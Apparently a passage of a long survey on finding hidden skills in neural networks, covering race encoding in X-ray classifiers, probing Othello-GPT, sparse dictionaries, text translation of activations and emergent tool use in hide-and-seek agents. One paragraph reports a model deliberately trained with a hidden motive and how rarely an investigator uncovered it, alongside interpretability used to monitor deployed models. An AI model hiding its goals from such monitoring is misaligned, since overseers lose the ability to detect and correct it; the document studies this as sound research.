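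The claim of perfect sensitivity is most likely to hold for the last layer, which can only add up the features it receives. An earlier layer could use information that the final features no longer show, as in the counting models described above.

### Resampling, multitask training and inspection

Glocker and colleagues propose combining the test with several other kinds of evidence to distinguish scenario B from scenario C. They first compare a disease network's errors across patient groups. They set the network's threshold to give an overall false-positive rate of 20% for "no finding", the label for an X-ray without signs of disease, so a false positive means calling a sick patient healthy. Among Black patients, the rate was 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC-CXR.

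These gaps might come from the network recognising race, but the groups also differ in other ways. Black patients in CheXpert were on average 5 to 8 years younger than the other patients, and 33% of their X-rays showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with 41% for White patients. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the test images, drawing some repeatedly and others not at all, until the groups matched in size, age and disease rates. The false positive rate for Black patients fell to 20% on CheXpert and 21% on MIMIC-CXR, so most of the gap had come from the make-up of the test set. On the resampled CheXpert images, however, the network still detected a smaller share of pleural effusion cases in Black patients (72%) than in White patients (78%).

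They also trained a multitask network to predict disease, sex and race together. The AUC for disease stayed about the same, though race labels might be expected to improve it if race helped with diagnosis. The multitask network's AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than the frozen-feature test got from the ordinary disease network. This gap counts against the explanation that the labels added nothing because the disease network already used race. If it had, the frozen-feature test should have predicted race almost as well as the multitask network did.

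Finally, they inspected the features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most, each at right angles to the others. In the disease network, the main direction separated sick patients from healthy ones and showed no obvious pattern by race. In the multitask network, the first direction mostly reflected sex, the second mostly disease, and the third and fourth mostly race. This resembles scenario B. The fact that disease and race ended up in different directions is informative, but the right angles between those directions are not, because the method imposes them.

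Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race, although they warn that their methods could miss weak effects. The network's scores for pleural effusion differed between Black patients and the other groups, and the remaining gap in detection has no clear explanation. A 2026 paper, *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, interprets the similarity to the ImageNet baseline to mean that racial shortcut learning occurred only to a minor extent, "if at all".

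In their follow-up, Glocker and colleagues applied the same inspection to a foundation model, a large model meant for reuse in many tasks, trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. They compared racial groups and sexes along the three directions that mainly captured disease. The foundation model showed significant differences in 10 of 12 comparisons, while the ordinary disease network showed them in 4 of 12. Classifiers built on the foundation model were also between 10.7% and 11.6% worse at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients than on average across groups. Together, these findings make bias in the model's features a plausible cause of the worse detection, but neither shows that the classifiers used information about race.

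### Error gaps across many models

Comparing many models gives better evidence that they use a patient attribute than testing one does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four patient attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. They used the frozen-feature test to measure how well an attribute could be read from each network's features, and compared this with the gap in errors between patient groups. For "No Finding", the gap was the difference in how often a network labeled sick patients healthy.

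Networks from which age could be read more accurately had larger performance gaps between young and old patients. The correlation was R = 0.82, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.71 for race in networks detecting effusions and 0.59 for sex in networks detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung.

This comparison largely avoids the baseline problem. All the networks started from ImageNet weights, so the information they inherited was the same and can't explain why some had larger error gaps than others. If the networks made no use of age, it would be surprising for its readability and the error gaps to rise together so closely.

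But something else could cause both to rise. The networks differed in settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. A setting that produces richer features could make age easier to read and separately change which patients the network gets wrong. Older patients also have more heart disease, so a network that gets better at recognising an enlarged heart will carry more information about age, even if it never uses age as a shortcut. The correlations also rest on fewer networks than the grid's size suggests, since the p-value reported with R = 0.82 corresponds to about 30 data points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can encode an attribute without using it, but still conclude that medical imaging AI "leverages demographic shortcuts".

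There is another reason error gaps between groups are an uncertain sign that a network uses group membership. Suppose a network calls an X-ray positive if it scores above 0.5. In the first group, healthy patients score 0.3 and sick patients 0.6. In the second, healthy patients score 0.55 and sick patients 0.85. The network ranks patients perfectly within each group, so both AUCs are 1.0, but every healthy patient in the second group gets a false positive. The second group's higher scores could come from the network recognising the group, or from differences in age or in how hospitals take the X-rays.

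In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray disease classifiers, built on nine public networks, at two hospitals. No classifier's AUC differed significantly between racial groups within a hospital. But false positive rates differed significantly for 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median gaps of 12 and 6 false positives per 100 X-rays without the disease.

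The pattern also appeared when Lotfinia and colleagues built classifiers on a network with random weights. A gap in false positives therefore doesn't show that a network learned to recognise race in training. It doesn't rule out the use of race either, because random features carry some information about race that a classifier trained on them could use.

### Removing an attribute from the features

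A more direct test is to remove an attribute from the features and measure what changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this for 24 attributes, 10 X-ray findings and six foundation models. They used linear regression to predict the features from the attribute, subtracted the prediction, trained a new disease classifier on what was left, and recorded how much its AUC fell.

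| Attribute | AUC for reading the attribute | Average fall in disease AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Removing the most readable attribute lowered the AUC least. Removing age lowered it by 0.012, much more than removing sex or race. The size of the drop depended mainly on how strongly the attribute was associated with the finding among patients, which explained about half of the variation, while readability explained less than another 1%.

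The negligible fall for race does not show that the original classifier ignored race. The method removes only what a linear model can read, and a small nonlinear network could still recover race from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues also trained a new classifier after each removal, so the result shows only that a classifier can do without the linear information about race.

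In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased the linearly readable information about sex, race and age together from two foundation models' features on CheXpert, and compared error gaps between patient groups before and after. Before erasure, classifiers built on either model called sick patients healthy more often if they were under 40 than if they were in the largest age group. With erasure, this gap fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points on BiomedCLIP and from 13.6 to 10.1 points on the other model. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points on BiomedCLIP, but with only three training runs this could be chance, and the gap barely changed on the other model.

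This is fairly good evidence that the classifiers used information about age, or about something closely related to it, but it is inconclusive for race. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, removed age together with two heart conditions and found no consistent change in the AUC gaps between age groups. Askari and Golnari measured errors at a fixed threshold instead, so both results could be right if age mainly shifts the scores of a whole group.

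### Race or something correlated with it

A network that predicts race well may be detecting something else that differs between the groups. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) tested this with echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart) in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. Networks trained to predict race from one hospital's videos had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.71 on another hospital's videos, far below the results for X-rays.

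Duffy and colleagues then changed the mix of patients in the training data. With equal proportions of men and women in each group, the AUC for telling White from non-White patients was 0.57. It rose to 0.84 as they increased the proportions of men among White patients and women among non-White patients to 100%. By then, a network could score well on "race" just by recognising sex. Doing the same with age raised the AUC to 0.85. Changing the racial mix hardly altered how well networks predicted sex or age.

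A model given only a list of each patient's other illnesses, without the video, predicted race with an AUC of 0.62. Known differences between racial groups could therefore account for most of the apparent skill with echocardiograms. They explain much less of it with X-rays, where Gichoya and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.65 from age, sex, diagnoses and body build combined.

In CheXpert, Black patients are younger on average than White patients and a larger share of them are women. Age and sex are both easy to read from an X-ray, so some of the frozen-feature test's AUC of 0.78 for race may come from the new layer combining information about the two. Repeating the test on groups matched for age and sex would show how much.

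### Audits for shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but has no clinical basis. For example, a model can identify a collapsed lung from the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Since 2025, researchers have published several methods for finding shortcuts before a hospital uses a model.

Some audits examine the data, which can uncover a risk before anyone trains a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) does this for a list of candidate attributes, which for photographs of skin lesions includes age, sex, skin colour and even the height and width of the image. It can't uncover risks from attributes that aren't on the list.

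Other audits compare maps of the image regions that influence a network. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara et al. (2025) trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, using data skewed by sex or race. They then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained to predict sex or race. For sex, the correlations between maps ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. For race, the correlation was 0.32 with one network design and 0.08 with another, which was not significant. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) develops the comparison into a method for locating shortcuts in an image. Overlapping maps are still compatible with scenario B, because two tasks can use the same region in different ways.

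*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 methods for detecting shortcuts and counted how many raised an alarm. Three of them raised an alarm every time on artificial data without any shortcut. Of the other ten, three or four flagged race on CheXpert, depending on the model, and two flagged it on MIMIC-CXR. The probes among these ten flagged sex but not race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that features encode race less linearly, so a probe might miss it. But Kim and colleagues read race from MIMIC-CXR with linear probes at an AUC of 0.83, so the cause may instead be the alarm threshold or the small sample of at most 2,000 X-rays.

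All of these audits need someone to name the suspicious attribute first. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, avoid this by hiding the part of the image where a doctor would look for the disease. They blacked out a box around the lungs in X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and trained networks on the rest. The AUC for pleural effusion was still at least 0.85, while a simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72. Networks trained on complete X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. In photographs of the eye, by contrast, networks could hardly detect glaucoma once the optic disc, where a doctor would look for it, was hidden.

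The audit can raise false alarms, because fluid collects at the edge of the lungs and some of it may lie outside the mask. When the audit correctly shows that a network is using something unexpected, researchers still have to find out what it is.

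## World states inside models trained only to predict the next token

The X-ray studies could read a patient's race from a network's features but could rarely show that the network used it. Models that predict sequences allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can choose sequences produced by a fully understood system, such as a board game, and then look for the system's state in the model's features. The items in a sequence are called tokens, and they may be characters, words, parts of words or moves in a game. The model is trained to predict the next token.

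### The sentiment unit

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes an early case. The researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next character. The network updated 4,096 internal numbers after each character it read. They then trained a linear probe on these numbers to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. A threshold on just one of the numbers, which they called the "sentiment unit", classified 92.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 together.

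Whether a customer liked a product affects which words come next in a review, so tracking sentiment improves the predictions. Training on reviews made sentiment unusually useful, though the training used no sentiment labels. Radford and colleagues also held the sentiment unit at a fixed value while the network generated reviews. A high value produced praise and a low value produced complaints, which showed that the network used the information it stored there.

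### A network trained on lists of Othello moves

Unlike sentiment, which is one number, a board position has 64 parts that change together. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A written list of moves gives only the square played each turn, such as "C4", so the colours have to be worked out from the whole game.

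For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such lists. It has eight layers, each computing 512 features per move, and its vocabulary is the 60 tiles where players can place discs. Its weights started out random, and it was given no information that a board exists or that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship games.

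The version trained on random games proposed an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on the original test games was still 0.02%.

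They then trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. A linear probe adds up the features with different weights. The other kind of probe has a hidden layer in between, which lets it respond to combinations of features. These are the error rates at the best layer of each network:

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
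| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Training on move lists cut the second probe's error from 25.4% to 1.7%. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, so even the untrained network's features preserve some information about the board. The corresponding baseline explained most of the race result in X-rays, but here a wide gap remains between the untrained and trained networks.

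### Black and white, or mine and yours

The linear probes did so badly that Li and colleagues concluded the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Neel Nanda and colleagues re-examined the same trained network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) and found that the probes had been testing for the wrong feature. The network represents which discs belong to the player about to move, and that player's colour changes every turn.

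Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe can't recover colour from m and t because it can add them but not multiply them, and m alone doesn't help because m = +1 means black on one turn and white on the next. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product.

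When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, the probes were more than 99% accurate in the later layers. Tracking the board this way suits the task because the rules are the same for both players. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes the exchange as resolving an apparent counterexample to the idea that networks represent facts as directions, meaning fixed combinations of their internal numbers. The exchange also shows why negative results call for caution, since a probe can fail when the researcher's categories differ from the network's.

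### Editing the board inside the network

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its internal board state, Li and colleagues changed that state and looked at which moves the network then predicted. If E6 held a white disc, for example, they adjusted the features until the probe read E6 as black and every other tile as before, then let the network finish its computation.

The adjustment uses the probe's loss L, which measures how far the probe's reading of the features x is from the desired board. Each step moves the features in the direction that reduces this loss fastest:

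x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

The number α sets the size of the step. Li and colleagues repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last. Changing one layer is not enough, because later layers also use information about earlier moves that still describes the old board.

Errors were illegal moves among the network's top predictions and legal moves missing from them, judged against the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game can reach the edited board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

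The probe's score alone supports only the claim that the board is "carried", since the score doesn't depend on the network's predictions. In the editing experiment, the probe determines which way to push the features, but the network's remaining layers produce the moves. After the edit, the predictions became correct for a different board, which is strong evidence that the network uses the board to choose moves. The edit should have made little difference if those layers did not use the information that the probe reads, and should have made the predictions worse in no particular way if it had only damaged the features.

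The hidden layer makes it hard to tell whether an edit of this kind changes more than the one tile. Nanda and colleagues reduced this worry by adding a multiple of one fixed direction for each tile, which worked about as well.

Li and colleagues also edited each tile in turn and measured how much this changed the probability of the predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the tiles that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other tiles mattered too. Expert players choose moves by looking at the whole board, so the state of those other tiles can help predict their moves.

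The result holds across several network designs. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work. This does strengthen the evidence that such networks reliably learn to represent the board, but it reveals less about how they compute it.

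### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with a hidden layer is the kind that might learn a task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this risk. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the features of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Random tags follow no grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

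Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task. But the large one could learn nonsense almost as well as grammar, so its 97.3% score is little evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word each word grammatically depends on, the large probe did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). The usual way to restrain a probe is dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units during training. Dropout did not reliably help, but making the hidden layer very small did.

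Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real task, not that it did. Selectivity is also an imperfect measure because control accuracy depends on the features as well as the probe. When Hewitt and Liang moved the linear probe from ELMo's first layer to its second, accuracy on parts of speech fell from 97.2% to 96.6%, but selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Control accuracy must therefore have dropped from 71.2% to 65.2%, although the type of probe was the same, probably because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is which. A layer can thus have higher selectivity because it encodes word identity less clearly, without representing grammar any better.

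Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a different measure, based on description length. It counts the bits needed to send the correct tags to someone who already has the features. The sender trains a probe on the tags sent so far and uses its predictions to compress the next batch. A tag to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. With 45 equally likely tags, the first ones take about 5.5 bits each, while a tag predicted with 90% probability takes only 0.15. If two probes reach the same accuracy, the one that needed more examples to get there will have used more bits along the way. When Voita and Titov applied this measure to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, random tags took several times as many bits as real ones, even for probes whose accuracies were close. The total still depends on the features, but unlike final accuracy, it also reflects how much work the probe had to do.

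Random labels work better as a control for words than for Othello boards, because words recur constantly and mid-game positions hardly ever do. An untrained network is a more practical control for Othello. The same type of probe had 15 times the error rate on the untrained network's features that it had on the trained network's, so the probe's capacity cannot explain the result.

### Controls in a study of written reasoning

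In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 25 reasoning tasks. They had each model write out its reasoning, saved the features at every token, and copied them one at a time into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. These copies led to the correct answer 17% of the time in LLaMA and 28% of the time in Qwen.

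A linear probe could predict which features would work, with average AUCs of 0.84 and 0.80. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose a linear probe because of Hewitt and Liang's concern, and they also ran control tasks. They tested every probe on questions left out of its training, since features from the same piece of reasoning closely resemble each other.

The intervention used a separate direction for each question, calculated as the average of the features that had worked minus half the average of those that had failed. Turning LLaMA's features towards this direction just before it answered raised its accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it wrote out its reasoning. Turning them towards the average of the failed features lowered accuracy to 9%. Both averages came from the same text, so the difference can't be due to the subject of the question.

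The researchers needed the correct answers to decide which features had worked, so nobody could get 85% this way on new questions. Some directions may carry little more than the answer itself. That would explain why a single direction averaged over a whole task did not raise accuracy above 46%. It would also fit an odd result for Qwen on questions about causes, where the probe was close to guessing (0.52) but the directions raised accuracy from 56% to 86%. A probe would find little in common among the features that work if they carry "yes" for one question and "no" for the next.

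### The case for many local rules

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a team including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager interpreted the Othello result more modestly. They examined individual neurons, the units that compute the network's internal numbers, and found many that each respond to one pattern in one small area of the board. They argue that the network uses a large collection of separate rules instead of a general procedure for updating the board. One such rule covers what happens to B4 after a move at A4 when certain nearby tiles are occupied.

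A network trained on Othello could plausibly identify legal moves, even perfectly, by learning many separate patterns. Whether a move is legal depends only on the straight lines running out from that tile. At least one of them must have a row of opposing discs with a friendly disc at the end. Counting every starting tile, direction and length of row gives roughly a thousand patterns, few enough for a network with thousands of neurons to learn separately.

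The experiments by Li and colleagues do not exclude the possibility that the network learned a collection of local rules. Leaving games that open with C5 out of the training data shows that the network didn't memorise games, but the same local patterns occur after the other three openings. The unreachable boards are a harder test in one sense, since the network cannot have seen them. Rules that each cover one line would still pass, because every line on an unreachable board can be ordinary. A more telling experiment would remove one pattern from all the training games, for example a long row along the top edge, while leaving the same pattern on the other edges. A general rule should carry over to the top edge, unlike a collection of local ones.

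On both readings, the network represents the board, and the editing experiment is evidence that it uses that representation. The readings differ on how the network computes the board, which matters for predicting how far the skill extends. A network that relies on a thousand local rules could fail on a pattern that was too rare to learn, even after millions of correct moves.

### Good predictions without the underlying law

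Vafa and colleagues raise a broader doubt in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated planets moving around suns and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were extremely accurate. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. In Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two bodies' masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas they found looked nothing like this and changed from one set of solar systems to another.

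The training objective didn't require the model to learn the law of gravitation. A planet repeats roughly the same ellipse, so a model can extend the curve from the planet's recent path without using the masses. Features that are sufficient for predicting positions can therefore be unsuitable for predicting forces.

When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models to write out the board, some of the boards contained mistakes but allowed the same next moves as the real one. This suggests that the models had learned to distinguish positions mainly by which moves can come next, which is all that the training objective scores.

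These results show that knowledge of the underlying law cannot be inferred from accurate prediction alone. They do not contradict the Othello edits, because the two experiments test different things. Li and colleagues trained probes on many labelled positions and showed that the network uses the information the probes decode to perform its original task. Vafa and colleagues tested transfer, meaning what a model readily learns from a few examples of a new task. A model can use information in its original task without transferring it to a new one. The failure with forces is also weaker evidence of absence than it may seem, because the orbit model might carry relevant quantities in a form that fine-tuning on forces did not bring out. A probe for black and white discs had similarly failed on a network that tracked discs as "mine" and "yours".

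### Sparse dictionaries

Every method so far requires someone to think of the skill first. Li and colleagues looked for a board because they knew the moves came from one. Researchers build a sparse dictionary from the features alone, aiming to break them into parts a person can recognise.

Single neurons seemed a poor place to look for such parts. In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspected that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. This can work if only a few concepts are active at a time. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is active, the direction of the two neurons' combined activity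 shows which one.

To recover the concepts, Bricken and colleagues approximated the neurons' activity x as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction, or dictionary entry; fᵢ(x) is how strongly that entry is active; and b is a constant. A second small network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns the entries. Its training penalises both errors in reproducing x and the total strength of the active entries, which pushes most strengths to zero. The language model had 512 neurons in the layer the researchers studied, and they trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries on 8 billion samples of activity. They could then look at the texts that activated an entry most strongly, and change its strength to see how the model's predictions changed.

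By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, such dictionaries worked on models with billions of parameters. Their survey also lists several failures: some entries never become active, some duplicate each other, and retraining the dictionary from a different random start can produce different entries. The last problem makes it harder to treat an entry as a skill that the model really has.

The original reason for building dictionaries is now also in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early examples of superposition. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that around 90% of the cases examined have one main job, with a neuron's positive and negative activity counted as separate cases. Responses that look unrelated often developed from one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and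 eventually "do it yourself". He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on where he draws the line between one job and two.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a compatible conclusion by studying what neurons add to a model's output, where earlier work had mostly studied what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on inputs that look unrelated, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. If this holds up, researchers may be able to search a model's own neurons for unexpected skills without training a dictionary first. They would still need to recognise a skill from its parts, and Shone and Dunlap find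 that a single fact usually involves many neurons.

### Translating internal activity into text

A newer approach describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with three copies of a language model. The first stays fixed and supplies samples of its internal activity. The second learns to turn each sample into a short text, and the third learns to reconstruct the sample from the text alone. Training rewards both when the reconstruction is close to the original. No one tells the second copy what to describe, so the method can bring up things that nobody thought to look for.

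Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the method in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) produced text describing a plan to end the line with "rabbit". Predicting one word at a time does not explicitly require planning ahead. The text also mentioned facts about users, such as their gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation.

The reward doesn't measure truth, so a text with some false details still earns a good score if the third copy can reconstruct the activity from it. One description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not occur in the original text. Researchers can catch such an error by checking the original, but they can't check statements about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

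Anthropic tested the method on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, which produced dozens of odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated investigator had to find the motive without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the method's text descriptions, and in less than 3% with other tools. This is a clear improvement, but the investigator still failed at least 85% of the time, even though the model was known to have a hidden motive. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for each sample of activity it describes.

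*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents a related technique that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. Gurnee and colleagues also intervene on these concepts, which can provide evidence that the model uses them, as a description alone cannot. However, the technique is designed to find what a model could say, so it may miss a skill that depends on processing that never takes a verbalizable form.

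Developers already rely on such tools to some extent. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Anthropic made the change partly because newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so their output reveals less. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translation into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic now uses it to monitor deployed models. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

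## Tool use and hacking in agents trained for other tasks

Interpretability tools are useful because a model's output may not reveal a skill. Agents, which act step by step in a game or on a computer, often show their skills openly, for example by building a fort in a game. Someone still has to notice the new behaviour among millions of games and establish that nobody trained the agent to do it. Researchers can do both in a published experiment with a simple reward, but outsiders rarely know enough about a commercial language model's training to be sure that nobody trained it for a particular skill.

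### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an area with three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents can move, grab nearby objects, and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

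A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody earns a reward. At each step after that, the hiders get +1 if the seekers can't see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose 10 for straying too far outside the play area. They get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

Six strategies appeared in turn:

| Team | Strategy | Games played by then |
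|---|---|---|
| Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| Hiders | Build a fort from boxes and walls, and lock it | About 25 million |
| Seekers | Push a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | About 110 million |
| Seekers | "Surf" to the fort on top of a box | 380 million |
| Hiders | Lock every box before building the fort | Later still |

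After the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, which Baker and colleagues had expected to be the end of the sequence, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, and step onto the box. In this simulation, agents can push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground, and a box moves with an agent that is holding it, so a seeker standing on a box could ride it to the fort.

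Competition explains why the agents learned to use tools without being rewarded for it. Suppose the hiders have perfected their forts. They earn +144 per game and the seekers −144, and chasing faster no longer helps the seekers. If a seeker happens to get over the wall and sees a hider for half of the 144 steps, its team's total rises from −144 to 0, so training reinforces the actions that got it there. Climbing a ramp would have gained much less before there were forts. Each team's success gives the other team a new task, a process the paper calls an autocurriculum. An agent training alone on a fixed task has little left to learn once it has solved that task.

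The rewards stayed the same in all of these experiments, but the skills that appeared depended on other training settings. One was batch size, the amount of experience that goes into each update of the network. The default was 64,000 short stretches of play. With 32,000, the agents needed only slightly more games to reach the ramp-locking stage, but with 16,000 or 8,000 they never reached it. Another setting was the information given to a second network, which estimates during training how well a game is going. When this network received only what the agents could see, rather than information about the whole area, the agents never progressed beyond using ramps.

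Randomising the surroundings also affected how many strategies emerged. With random walls and rooms, all six appeared even when each team had one agent and there were always seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, only four appeared, and only two when team sizes were also fixed. In some of these simpler worlds, hiders carried boxes as shields instead of building forts. Someone who had trained agents only with a small batch or in an empty room might have concluded that hide-and-seek doesn't teach them to use ramps.

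Baker and colleagues made tool use likely by filling the area with boxes and ramps and letting agents lock them, but they did not foresee every use. In one variant, the seekers had to collect food and the hiders had to protect it. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers couldn't move, then walled them in with boxes.

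### Counting what agents do with objects

The reward is a poor guide to when a new skill appears. If both teams improve at the same rate, neither team's score changes. The hiders' score even fell after they had learned to lock all the boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all.

Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, with separate figures for the preparation phase. Hiders moved and locked more boxes during preparation when they began to build forts. Ramps moved more in the main part of the game when seekers began to use them. The number of boxes locked during preparation rose again once hiders began to defend against surfing.

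These counts work well for confirming a strategy someone has already seen, but they are less useful for discovering one, because a person has to choose the right count in advance. Box surfing, the strategy that surprised the researchers most in the main game, caused only a slight rise in box movement, and a seeker pushing a box around aimlessly could cause the same rise. As Baker and colleagues point out, the total distance an object moves doesn't show its direction. In the food game, box movement could rise whether the hiders were enclosing the food or enclosing the seekers, so someone had to watch the games to tell which.

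The same difficulty affected a rival training method that rewards agents for reaching situations they have rarely seen. Agents moved boxes most when the researchers defined a situation by the boxes' positions alone, and much less when the definition also included rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe. The agents could earn the reward in many ways unrelated to moving boxes, so the researchers had to decide by hand which kinds of novelty were interesting.

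### A suite of transfer tests

Baker and colleagues also proposed measuring skills by transfer. They built five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions, and trained three sets of agents on each. One set had already played hide-and-seek, another had been rewarded for novelty, and the third started from random weights.

| Task | What the agent must do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
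|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than novelty-trained agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it, and go back to the start | Slightly better than both other sets |
| Sequential lock | Discover the right order for locking four boxes | Slightly better than both other sets |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both other sets |
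| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as untrained agents, reached slightly more slowly |

Object counting is a probe, so it tests whether the agent carries information about hidden objects. The other four tasks use fine-tuning, so they test how readily the agent can adapt what it learned.

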